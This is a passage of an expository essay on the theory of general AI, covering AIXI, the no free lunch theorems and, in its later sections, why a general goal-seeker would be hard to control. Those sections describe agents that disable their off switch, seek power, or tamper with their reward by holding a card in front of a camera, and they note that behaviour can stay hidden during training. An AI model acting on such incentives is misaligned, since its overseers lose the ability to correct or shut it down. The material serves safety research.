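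The ninth domain was a version of the video game Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings and anything in its direct line of sight. A complete search four moves ahead would cover about 10^31 combinations of encoded actions, observations and rewards. The agent instead sampled 500 futures. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

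MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every domain where the researchers compared them. The researchers wrote their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed. An important advance over the General Problem Solver was that the agent learned how each environment worked instead of needing people to describe it. People still chose some settings for each domain, including how many recent bits the agent could use (32 to 96) and how many steps ahead it planned (2 to 12). The researchers also added random exploration because fully calculating when to explore required too much computation.

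The agent's range was much narrower than AIXI's. Veness and colleagues wrote that expecting it to handle real images or sound would be unrealistic, because this would require a huge tree and prohibitive amounts of experience. The agent also needed five million actions to master poker with a three-card deck. Lighthill's warning about drawing conclusions from small problems applies here.

### A bad reference machine

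Faster computers would not remove the dependence on the reference machine. For prediction, a bad choice of machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total error. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no comparable protection. A forecaster sees its mistakes, but an agent doesn't see what would have followed from the actions it didn't take, so a false belief about those actions can last forever.

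"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" mainly relies on a "dogmatic" prior. For any policy that a program can compute, such as always pressing the left button, one can choose a reference machine that gives half of the starting weight to a world that punishes deviation. This world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. As long as the agent obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so the evidence never lowers the weight given to the punishing one.

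Suppose the normal mixture has a starting weight of 0.05 and the threat has 0.5. AIXI then gives the threat a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. If the largest possible reward is 1, deviating from the policy can earn at most about 0.09 on average. AIXI will therefore keep following the policy whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1, however much better the alternatives really are. With such a prior, AIXI can get only a third of the bits right in a prediction task where random guessing would get half.

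The same proof applies to the Legg–Hutter measure. An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when the evaluator uses another, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on some machine. Legg and Hutter had presented universal computation as an unbiased basis for comparing agents, but these results mean that any score has to be reported with the reference machine used to compute it. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" and that no objective, nontrivial proof of its optimality remained.

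The theorem proves that harmful machines exist, but it doesn't imply that an ordinary programming language would have this effect. Leike and Hutter regard their examples as unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, though someone would still have to choose the standard one.

Extra exploration is a partial remedy. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, tries actions that AIXI would avoid. Its average performance approaches the best still available to it in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. The serious weakness of this guarantee is that an agent caught in an inescapable trap also meets it, since nothing better remains for the agent to do. BayesExp must even take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

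### An agent outside its own world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its rule for choosing actions. This assumption is false for any agent someone could build, because the agent's hardware would be part of the world.

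The separation causes problems even in a world with just two AIXI agents. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour doesn't meet that condition, so its hypotheses don't include a world with another AIXI, and its predictions are no longer guaranteed to become accurate. Adding each agent to the other's list of hypotheses doesn't solve this, because the longer list changes the first agent's best policy, which may then be missing from the second agent's list. Extending the second list creates the same problem for the first agent.

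In 2015 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed solving this problem with "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the same device. AIXI agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach but note that it still describes an agent with unlimited computation.

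They also examined a more direct change, in which the agent predicts its own actions and everything else as a single sequence. This agent, which they called joint AIXI, can fail even in a simple world where it chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent's mixture never reliably assigns a high probability to the next reward matching the action. This result is limited because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities sum to 1 fixes the problem for every deterministic environment. It is an open question whether this works when outcomes are random.

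Meulemans and colleagues used joint prediction to study how agents treat other agents similar to themselves. Each hypothesis their agents consider is a whole "universe" that contains both the agent and its surroundings. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. The preference for short programs therefore leads each agent to expect similar agents to behave as it does.

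This expectation can change what the agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by defecting. But if an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability p, and treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting. It therefore cooperates if p is above 5/7. Not everyone accepts this as rational, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Under standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect even against an exact copy.

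The theory works only if the agents' hypotheses include their own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues met this condition by extending reflective oracles and defining a new kind of predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which can predict the behaviour of agents that rely on it. They proved that such a predictor exists, and present the agents built on it as theoretical ideals, not designs for a working system.

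## 1995–2026: the no free lunch theorems and the answers to them

Leike and Hutter's results concern one idealised agent, but the no free lunch theorems apply to every learner, including those that run on real computers. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. Some readers have taken this to mean that general-purpose AI is impossible. Nobody disputes the mathematics, which is mostly counting, but people disagree about what follows from it.

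### The counting proof

Suppose a learner has to work out an unknown function that gives one of k labels to each of n inputs. Such a function can be written as a table with n rows and a label in each row, so there are k^n possible functions. After the learner sees the labels of m inputs, each of the other n − m rows could still hold any of the k labels, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data.

Choosing a label for any input the learner hasn't seen fixes one more row and leaves n − m − 1 rows free, so k^(n−m−1) of the functions that fit the data give the input that label. This number is the same for every label, so any prediction is right for exactly one in k of the functions that fit, which is no better than a random guess.

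In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the inputs and the labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18, so n and k are both 19. The learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) is correct for about 15 quintillion of them.

Most people would guess that f(x) = x and predict 0. But another function fits the data equally well:

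f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where results wrap around at 19 as hours do on a clock.

At 4, 8 and 11 one bracket is zero, so the function returns x. At 0 the product of the brackets is −352, and adding 361 (19 times 19) gives 9.

Statisticians usually advise choosing from a small set of functions, because a large set will contain many that fit by accident. This advice doesn't favour either function, because the first belongs to the set of straight lines and the second to the set of cubics that begin x³ − 4x², and both sets contain 361 functions. Preferring low powers of x would pick the line, but it would fail badly on other functions that people find simple, such as rounding each number down to a multiple of ten.

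### Wolpert's theorems for learning and search

Wolpert's 1996 theorem extends this reasoning to the average performance of learning algorithms. The theorem covers only errors on inputs outside the training data, since a learner can get the others right by memorising them. Wolpert (2020) restates the result in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, saying that all learning algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems. This holds when errors are simply counted, but not for every way of measuring them.

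Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with a simple example. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether its oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and nasty bowls. Every learner makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the remaining one. A learner that always predicts "tasty" therefore has the same overall record as one that predicts the opposite of the previous day's result, although they succeed on different sequences.

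Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A scientist holds back part of the data, tests each algorithm on that part and keeps the one with the fewest errors. A second scientist practises "anti-cross-validation" and keeps the one with the most errors. Averaged over all problems, the second scientist does as well as the first. Wolpert argues that preferring the first procedure therefore involves an assumption about the world, which nobody has managed to write down. He doesn't claim that the two would do equally well in practice, and he finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose the second.

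In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search. A search algorithm tests candidate solutions one after another, without repeating any, to find, for example, the one with the lowest score. All such algorithms do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. On average, an algorithm that always moves towards lower scores finds a low-scoring solution no sooner than one that moves towards higher scores.

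This can happen even when the average covers only some functions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) credits Schumacher, Vose and Whitley with extending the theorem to smaller sets that are "closed under permutation". A set is closed if shuffling the values of any function in it among the inputs gives a function that is also in the set. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. Shuffling can only move the prize to another of these doors, so the set is closed, and any order of opening the doors takes two attempts on average. If the prize is never behind the third door, the set is no longer closed and the order matters. Opening the first two doors first takes 1.5 attempts on average, while starting with the third takes 2.5.

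Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally over a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Such sets are extremely rare. With ten doors, each of which may or may not hide a prize, there are 1,024 arrangements and about 10^308 sets of arrangements, of which only 2,047 are closed. In an earlier paper, *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, they argued that the kinds of problem people need to solve are unlikely to be closed. Route planning is a plausible example. Routes that share most of their roads take similar times, and shuffling the times among the routes would destroy this pattern.

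### Do the theorems rule out general-purpose AI?

The argument against general-purpose AI is that each kind of problem needs its own algorithm. Under the no free lunch theorem, no algorithm beats any other on average over all problems, so an algorithm can do well on some problems only by doing badly on others. Yann LeCun has used the theorem to argue that no intelligence is truly general.

The argument depends on a uniform average over functions, nearly all of which have no pattern. At most about one in 500,000 strings of 1,000 bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Under a uniform distribution, every unseen label is like the roll of a fair die, whatever the learner has seen before. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called this a universe "in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, all learners do equally badly there, but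 this is weak evidence about how they do in a universe where traffic, languages and molecules follow regular patterns.

The step from "every learner needs a bias" to "every task needs its own bias" is also invalid. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't require averaging over problems. Under this version, any learner that relies only on data does badly on some problem that another learner does well on. This rules out a method that is best at everything, but not one that does well on every problem people care about, because all its failures could be on problems that nobody ever meets. Russell wanted a proof that a general method is near-optimal across some class of problems, and the theorem only implies that this class can't contain every function.

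Wolpert has answered the objection that the theorems weight all functions equally. An algorithm's expected performance depends on how well its results on each function match how likely each function is. Showing that the distribution of functions isn't uniform doesn't establish that it suits a particular algorithm, since it might suit a rival better. If one averages over all possible distributions, every algorithm again performs equally well.

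Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the uniform average up a level, where it still needs justification. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the universe assigning probabilities to learning problems. Wolpert is right that defenders of general methods have to argue that their methods match the world, but someone who claims such methods are impossible has to argue for the uniform average, which the theorem does not justify.

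### Biases that people supply

Wolpert's theorem seems to conflict with statisticians' much earlier proofs that some learning methods work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the apparent conflict by distinguishing learners that take only data from learners that also take a model. The model is a set of candidate functions, or a prior over them, that expresses assumptions about the problem.

The simplest method of this kind receives a set F of functions and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n examples. If the examples are independent draws from a single source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best function in F by at most

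√(ln|F| / 2n), where |F| is the number of functions in the set.

With a million functions and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points, wherever the examples come from. A method that picks the function with the most mistakes on the examples will end up just as close to the worst function in F. This is a strong reason to prefer the first method when both choose from the same set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar argument for preferring cross-validation to its opposite.

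Wolpert doesn't accept that such guarantees settle the matter. They hold the true function fixed and average over data the learner might have received, although in practice the learner knows the data and not the function. They also count errors on inputs the learner has already seen. He argues that nobody can turn them into a statement about errors on new inputs without assuming something about which functions are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that including the inputs already seen often makes little difference in practice. The rest of the disagreement is part of the long-running dispute between Bayesian statisticians, who average over hypotheses, and frequentists, who average over data.

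Even if the guarantee is sound, it is only that the result will be close to the best in the set. A learner limited to straight lines will do badly if the truth is the cubic. The choice of model needs its own justification, which will rest on earlier inferences that also make assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this threatens an endless regress.

General-purpose AI faces a more practical difficulty. The method is general because people supply a suitable model for each application, much as they wrote a new table of differences for each of the General Problem Solver's puzzles. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also note that method and model are hard to separate in deep neural networks. For one such network to handle many tasks without new engineering, its bias has to suit all of them.

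### One bias for many tasks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that a single inductive bias can suit a wide range of tasks. Real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and neural networks favour low-complexity patterns, even in fields they were not designed for.

To test the claim about data, they used trained networks to compress the labels in datasets. A network can be used to encode a label in about as many bits as its log loss on that label. With ten equally common labels, plain encoding takes about 3.3 bits per label, but a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 0.15. The network also takes up space, so the researchers added its compressed size and the size of the code needed to run it. The total was still far below the plain encoding for most of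 the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard image datasets. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much. The researchers also proved that if the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing.

The researchers began their tests of networks by deliberately giving convolutional networks data they were not designed for. These networks are designed for images and treat neighbouring pixels as related. The researchers took tables on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels now had nothing to do with each other, which broke the networks' main built-in assumption, but the networks still performed well. The researchers attributed this almost entirely to a preference for simple solutions. They used a network's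 training errors, its compressed size and the number of examples to calculate an upper limit on its error rate for new data. This limit was close to the error rate they measured.

They then tested language models on number sequences that come from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

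GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so the researchers also generated sequences with an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, whose parameters were set at random. Among sequences of ten binary symbols, it produced repetitive ones such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 far more often than expected by chance. The preference therefore existed to some degree before training, and training strengthened it.

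Goldblum and colleagues showed that one image model can do well on both small and large datasets, although people commonly believe that small datasets need small models and large datasets need large ones. They combined a small network that does well on small datasets with a large one that does well on large datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination matched the better of the two at both sizes.

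These experiments are good evidence against the idea that every task needs a specially designed bias. They tell us less about how wide a range of tasks one bias can handle. The sequence tests defined complexity in terms of short formulas or the length of a repeating unit, both much narrower measures than Kolmogorov complexity, and none of the tests involved acting in an environment. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, perform a limited amount of computation on each input. They therefore cannot carry out many simple algorithms, and they fail on some easy recursive problems.

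### Learning how to learn

The case for a shared bias is that simple patterns have worked on past datasets, so a learner should expect them on the next one. The strongest rejoinder is that the no free lunch theorem applies to this inference too. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating each whole function as a single label. After a learner has completely solved any number of problems, the next can be any of the k^n functions from n inputs to k labels, and each function comes next in equally many possible futures. With three inputs and two labels, there are eight functions. Even if a learner had met the same one in a thousand consecutive problems, each of the eight would still come next in one-eighth of the possible futures.

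The theorem also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day the creatures face one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those three. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number. Selection can improve performance on new tests only if the population had a useful bias to begin with. Real evolution probably started with such a bias, since molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

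This seems correct as a point about justification, since no amount of past success can prove, without some further assumption, that a bias will keep working. But it is a poor argument against general-purpose AI in particular, because it applies equally to human scientists and to the expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the question of ultimate justification comes down to the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Anyone who accepts that people can learn from experience already grants the kind of assumption a machine would need.

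### Solomonoff induction with background information

In September 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues proposed an answer that doesn't require the world to be simple. They accept that nobody can guarantee good predictions, and ask instead whether a learner could have done better with any method available to it.

Their learner uses Solomonoff induction, the weighted mixture of all programs, but its programs can also read a store of background information, q, which might contain all the software on a computer and a copy of the World Wide Web. A program's weight still depends on its length, but a program can now be short because it fetches long content instead of containing it. For example, a short command can download the full text of *Hamlet*.

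Suppose a rival predictor has code p, and both predict the same data x. The theorem says that

loss of Solomonoff induction with q − loss of the rival ≤ I + c.

The losses are total log losses in bits. I is the amount by which the first learner's loss would fall if its programs could read p as well as q. It therefore measures how much information about the data the rival's code adds to q. The constant c depends only on the reference machine.

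If the learner's programs could read p, one short program in the mixture could run the rival, so the mixture would lose at most c bits more than the rival. Removing access to p raises the mixture's loss by I, by definition. Without p, the mixture therefore loses at most I + c bits more than the rival.

If x is the results of 100 tennis matches and q contains no information about the winners, a rival whose code contains all the results loses nothing, while Solomonoff induction loses about 100 bits. The rival does better only because someone put the results in its code. If the rival instead has a million lines of code unrelated to the matches, the theorem allows it no advantage for them, whereas a bound based on the length of its code would allow an enormous one. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short procedure, even one that uses random numbers, can't reliably produce code with much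 extra information about x. Engineers who know only what is in q therefore can't expect to design a predictor much better than Solomonoff induction.

Wolpert had rejected an earlier reply from algorithmic information theory, the study of program length and complexity, because it merely assumed that short programs were more likely to be true. The 2026 theorem avoids that objection because it holds for every possible sequence x. It holds even in a patternless world, but Solomonoff induction and all its realistic rivals do badly there.

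The theorem has other limits. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the result sets a standard for general-purpose predictors but doesn't provide a usable predictor. It also applies only to log loss, not to the number of wrong guesses. On at least one sequence, Solomonoff induction gets every bit wrong, although one of two simple programs, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, would get at least half of them right. Ebtekar and colleagues think such a sequence is unlikely to occur naturally. They describe the evidence that modern networks approximate Solomonoff induction as preliminary. Because the theorem is about prediction, it doesn't fix the weakness Leike and Hutter found in AIXI.

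### What counts as simple

Several of these answers rely on simplicity, and philosophers have long questioned whether that reliance is justified. Nelson Goodman's example was the word "grue", which applies to things that people examine before a certain date and find green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. "Green" looks simpler because English has a word for it. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, the definition of "green" would mention a date.

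The same problem affects program length, since the choice of reference machine determines which programs are short. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly finds that statistical learning theory can justify a method relative to a model but cannot justify any model absolutely, because every set of hypotheses is a bad choice in some situations.

Critics of Solomonoff induction as a gold standard include Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg. Ebtekar and colleagues respond that every language the learner knows is already in its background information, so what matters is how easily the learner can reach a method from what it already knows. This is a reason to use the best method available, but it gives no assurance that the method's predictions will be true.

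Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer not to rely on a general assumption about the world. They follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference needs some assumption but that no single assumption has to lie behind them all. This describes much of science well, because a chemist and an economist rely on different background knowledge. It fits general-purpose AI less well, because a system that meets new types of problem without human help must either find suitable assumptions for each type or start with a bias that works for all of them.

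The choice of bias also affects whether a system behaves safely. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Goodman's example by supposing that some condition holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once people use the system. They define "saferous" responses as safe while the condition holds and dangerous afterwards. A system trained only on safe responses has also been trained only on saferous ones, so the examples can't determine whether it will go on to give safe responses or saferous ones. They note that most techniques for getting round a language model's safeguards can be seen as introducing a condition of this kind.

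## 2008–2022: why a general goal-seeker would be hard to control

A good inductive bias helps a machine work out what is true across many problems, but the machine's objective still has to come from people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a 1951 radio broadcast in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

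Between 2008 and 2022, researchers turned these worries into arguments with explicit premises, and in some cases into theorems. Most of the premises concern either how much of the world a system can model or whether it maximises a fixed objective. A system can model much of the world without maximising any objective, and vice versa.

### The standard model

Russell notes that fields besides AI also use the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective. Control engineers minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected losses, and economists maximise the welfare of groups.

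The main difficulty is writing the objective. In one of Russell's examples, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and the car, following this literally, drives at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, the car still accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic, and perhaps pushes other cars aside to save a few seconds. When an objective gives no weight to something, the best plan may sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in something the objective does include.

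Engineers can manage this problem in driving because the damage is local and they can find many of the omissions in simulators and test drives. Russell is concerned about highly capable systems that affect the whole world, because engineers have no simulator for them and would not get a second attempt.

An AI system with a fixed objective can do harm even without a broad model of the world. The algorithms that choose social media posts don't represent human minds, or even the fact that humans exist. Russell argues that they can still increase clicks by pushing users towards more extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. This mechanism requires only an objective and feedback from users, though researchers dispute how much it has happened in practice.

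If a system cannot interfere with being corrected, its designers don't have to get the objective right the first time. They can watch the system, switch it off and correct it.

### What a broader model adds

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, cannot interfere with attempts to switch it off. Its knowledge of the rules consists of two subroutines, one that generates legal moves and one that determines who has won. Russell points out that if someone gave it the goal of visiting a planet that orbits the star Proxima Centauri, it would search through billions of sequences of Go moves without success. It could never find a plan involving its power cable for the same reason. AlphaGo fits the standard model perfectly, and its single fixed objective is safe because it can represent only Go.

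A system that models the world could search a much larger set of actions in the same way. Its model would include its operators, so its plans could include persuading or deceiving them. The model would also include the off switch and the channel that delivers the system's reward, whether that is a button, a file or a person's typed rating.

Breadth makes these options harder to rule out. Designers of a narrow system can leave its off switch out of its model, but they can't easily do this with a system that is supposed to learn about everything, including computers and the people who run them. Breadth alone doesn't make a system use these options. A search engine may index thousands of pages about off switches, but it doesn't plan. Breadth isn't strictly necessary either, since a programmer could write a tiny program with two actions, one of which disables its off switch.

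### Instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their objectives from changing, unless designers took steps to prevent it. He gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. If people changed its objective to playing draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, so the change would be a loss by its current objective.

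Instrumental goals are goals a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Avoiding shutdown is one, and Russell explains why: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". To avoid shutdown, a coffee-fetching robot needs only to predict that it can't fetch the coffee once it is shut down, even if it has no survival instinct. Money, computing power and knowledge are also instrumental goals, since they are useful for almost any objective.

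The argument that a goal-seeking system would disable its off switch depends on four assumptions: the system plans by predicting consequences, its model of the world includes the switch, it can disable the switch, and nothing in its objective counts against doing so. A system that can handle many types of problems would have such a model and would usually be able to disable the switch. The other two assumptions are about how the system chooses its actions and what its objective contains.

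They also leave open how strong the incentive is. Suppose the robot predicts a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and its only objective is to deliver the coffee. Disabling the switch first would raise its chance of success from 95% to 100%. But if disabling the switch carried a 10% chance of spilling the coffee, the robot would be more likely to succeed if it left the switch alone. A system therefore won't always pursue something just because it is useful for many goals, although a more capable robot might find a way to disable the switch without spilling anything.

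Some critics reject the argument altogether. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Yann LeCun, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell among those who have suggested that such fears come from treating machines like people. The paper responds with mathematics that makes no reference to human psychology.

### The power-seeking theorem

In their theory, an environment is a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. The theorem concerns which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a fixed environment.

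A small graph illustrates this. An agent can either shut down permanently or walk into a corridor. From the corridor, it can enter room A or room B and stay there forever. If the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, only its final state matters. The table shows every way to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three final states.

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Optimal choice |
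|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go to A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go to A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go to B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go to B |

Avoiding shutdown is optimal in four of the six cases because the best of the three final states is more often one of the two beyond the corridor than shutdown. Any other three different numbers would give the same count. The agent has no preference for survival itself.

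Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)], taken over a range of reward functions.

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can obtain from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later reward counts. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

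If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that has shut down receives the same random number forever, so its power is 1/2. From the corridor it can choose the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. An agent that walks into the corridor is therefore seeking power in this sense, and for most reward functions this is also the optimal choice if the agent is patient. An agent that cares only about the next step would compare the rewards for shutdown and the corridor, and would prefer each half the time.

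The general theorem starts from any reward function, which needn't be random, and considers all the ways of shuffling its values among the states. If an agent that maximises average reward can reach at least one other state where it can stay forever, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least as many of these versions as shutting down is. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result for a slightly larger graph from at least half of the versions to at least three-quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

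An action that gains more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues built an environment in which one action led to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that gained less power was optimal with a probability of 2/3, because seeking more power was usually a detour.

Critics' objection to the no free lunch theorems also applies to the word "most" here. Turner and colleagues' theorem counts every shuffled reward function equally, but engineers don't choose reward functions at random. The researchers acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proofs cover only optimal agents that can see their whole environment. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at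 other agents' expense.

Breadth matters because it determines which states are in the agent's graph. An agent that keeps Pac-Man alive seeks power in the formal sense, but it is not a threat because its graph contains only the game. Power also depends on what an agent knows. Turner and colleagues note that some choice of lottery ticket would win, but that this does not give a person the power to win the lottery. When they measured power by the policies an agent could find, power increased as the agent learned more about its environment. A general learner could therefore become able to use options that were previously available only in theory.

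### Tampering with the reward

The shortest route to a high score may be to change how the score reaches the agent. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents patterned after AIXI that had access to a "delusion box", a device that let them rewrite their own observations. They compared four objectives:

| Agent's objective | Why it would or would not use the box |
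|---|---|
| Maximise reward | It would, because it can write the highest reward into its own input |
| Reach a goal defined by its observations | It would, because it can fake the observations |
| Predict its next observation correctly | It would, because it can make its input easy to predict |
| Gain knowledge of its environment | It would not, because faked observations contain no new information |

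The knowledge-seeking agent was as general as the other three but didn't deceive itself, so generality alone doesn't cause self-deception. The box could satisfy the other three objectives by changing the agent's inputs.

Ring and Orseau's agents had unlimited computing power and a built-in tampering device. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to derive the problem from weaker assumptions. They imagined a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: reward depends on the number on the box, or on the number the camera sees.

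The agent can test which of the two explanations is right by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a day, 1,000 days remain, and the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of only 10%. The agent loses at most one day's reward, 0.6, by running the test. If the camera explanation is right, it gains 0.4 on each of the other 999 days, so the expected gain is about 40. After a successful test, the best plan would include preventing people from removing the card.

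This argument assumes that the agent has a model broad enough to form hypotheses about cameras and cards, plans to maximise long-run reward, has no strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended, loses little by experimenting, and can prevail if people try to stop it. Any of these assumptions could be false. For example, an agent that counted only today's reward would expect 0.64 from the test (a 10% chance of 1 and a 90% chance of 0.6, if the box's number stayed at 0.6 that day), but would have no reason to guard the card for tomorrow.

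In 2022 Turner challenged the idea that a trained system would aim at reward. He argued that in common forms of reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice, lift and drop rubbish. Training wouldn't automatically make the robot want reward, just as evolution selected people for having descendants without making that their main aim. A far-sighted robot might even avoid its reward button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something other than rubbish.

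Turner accepted that AIXI would tamper with its reward, since AIXI maximises reward by definition, but he doubted that real training leads to anything like AIXI. His objection also limits what his own theorem implies about trained systems, because the theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. Trained systems could still have instrumental goals, however, since even a robot that cared only about rubbish could have a reason to resist shutdown.

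Critics replied that some systems do search explicitly for actions with high predicted reward, and that a network trained by a simple method could learn to plan in the same way. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that language models already learn a concept of reward from their training text, which later training could strengthen. We can't work out from the mathematics which goals training produces, so answering that requires experiments on trained models.

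### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors proposed keeping the broad model but changing the fixed objective. Their robot tries to maximise value for a human but is uncertain what the human values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, and the robot doesn't. The expected values are:

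- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Its advantage over acting at once is 4, the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

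This works only if the human's choice carries information. If something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch half the time, leaving it connected would be worth only 1 on average, and the robot would do better to disable it and get 2. A robot that treats a person as a source of random interruptions has the same incentive.

The next table varies the robot's confidence and lets the human choose wrongly 1 time in 20.

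| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
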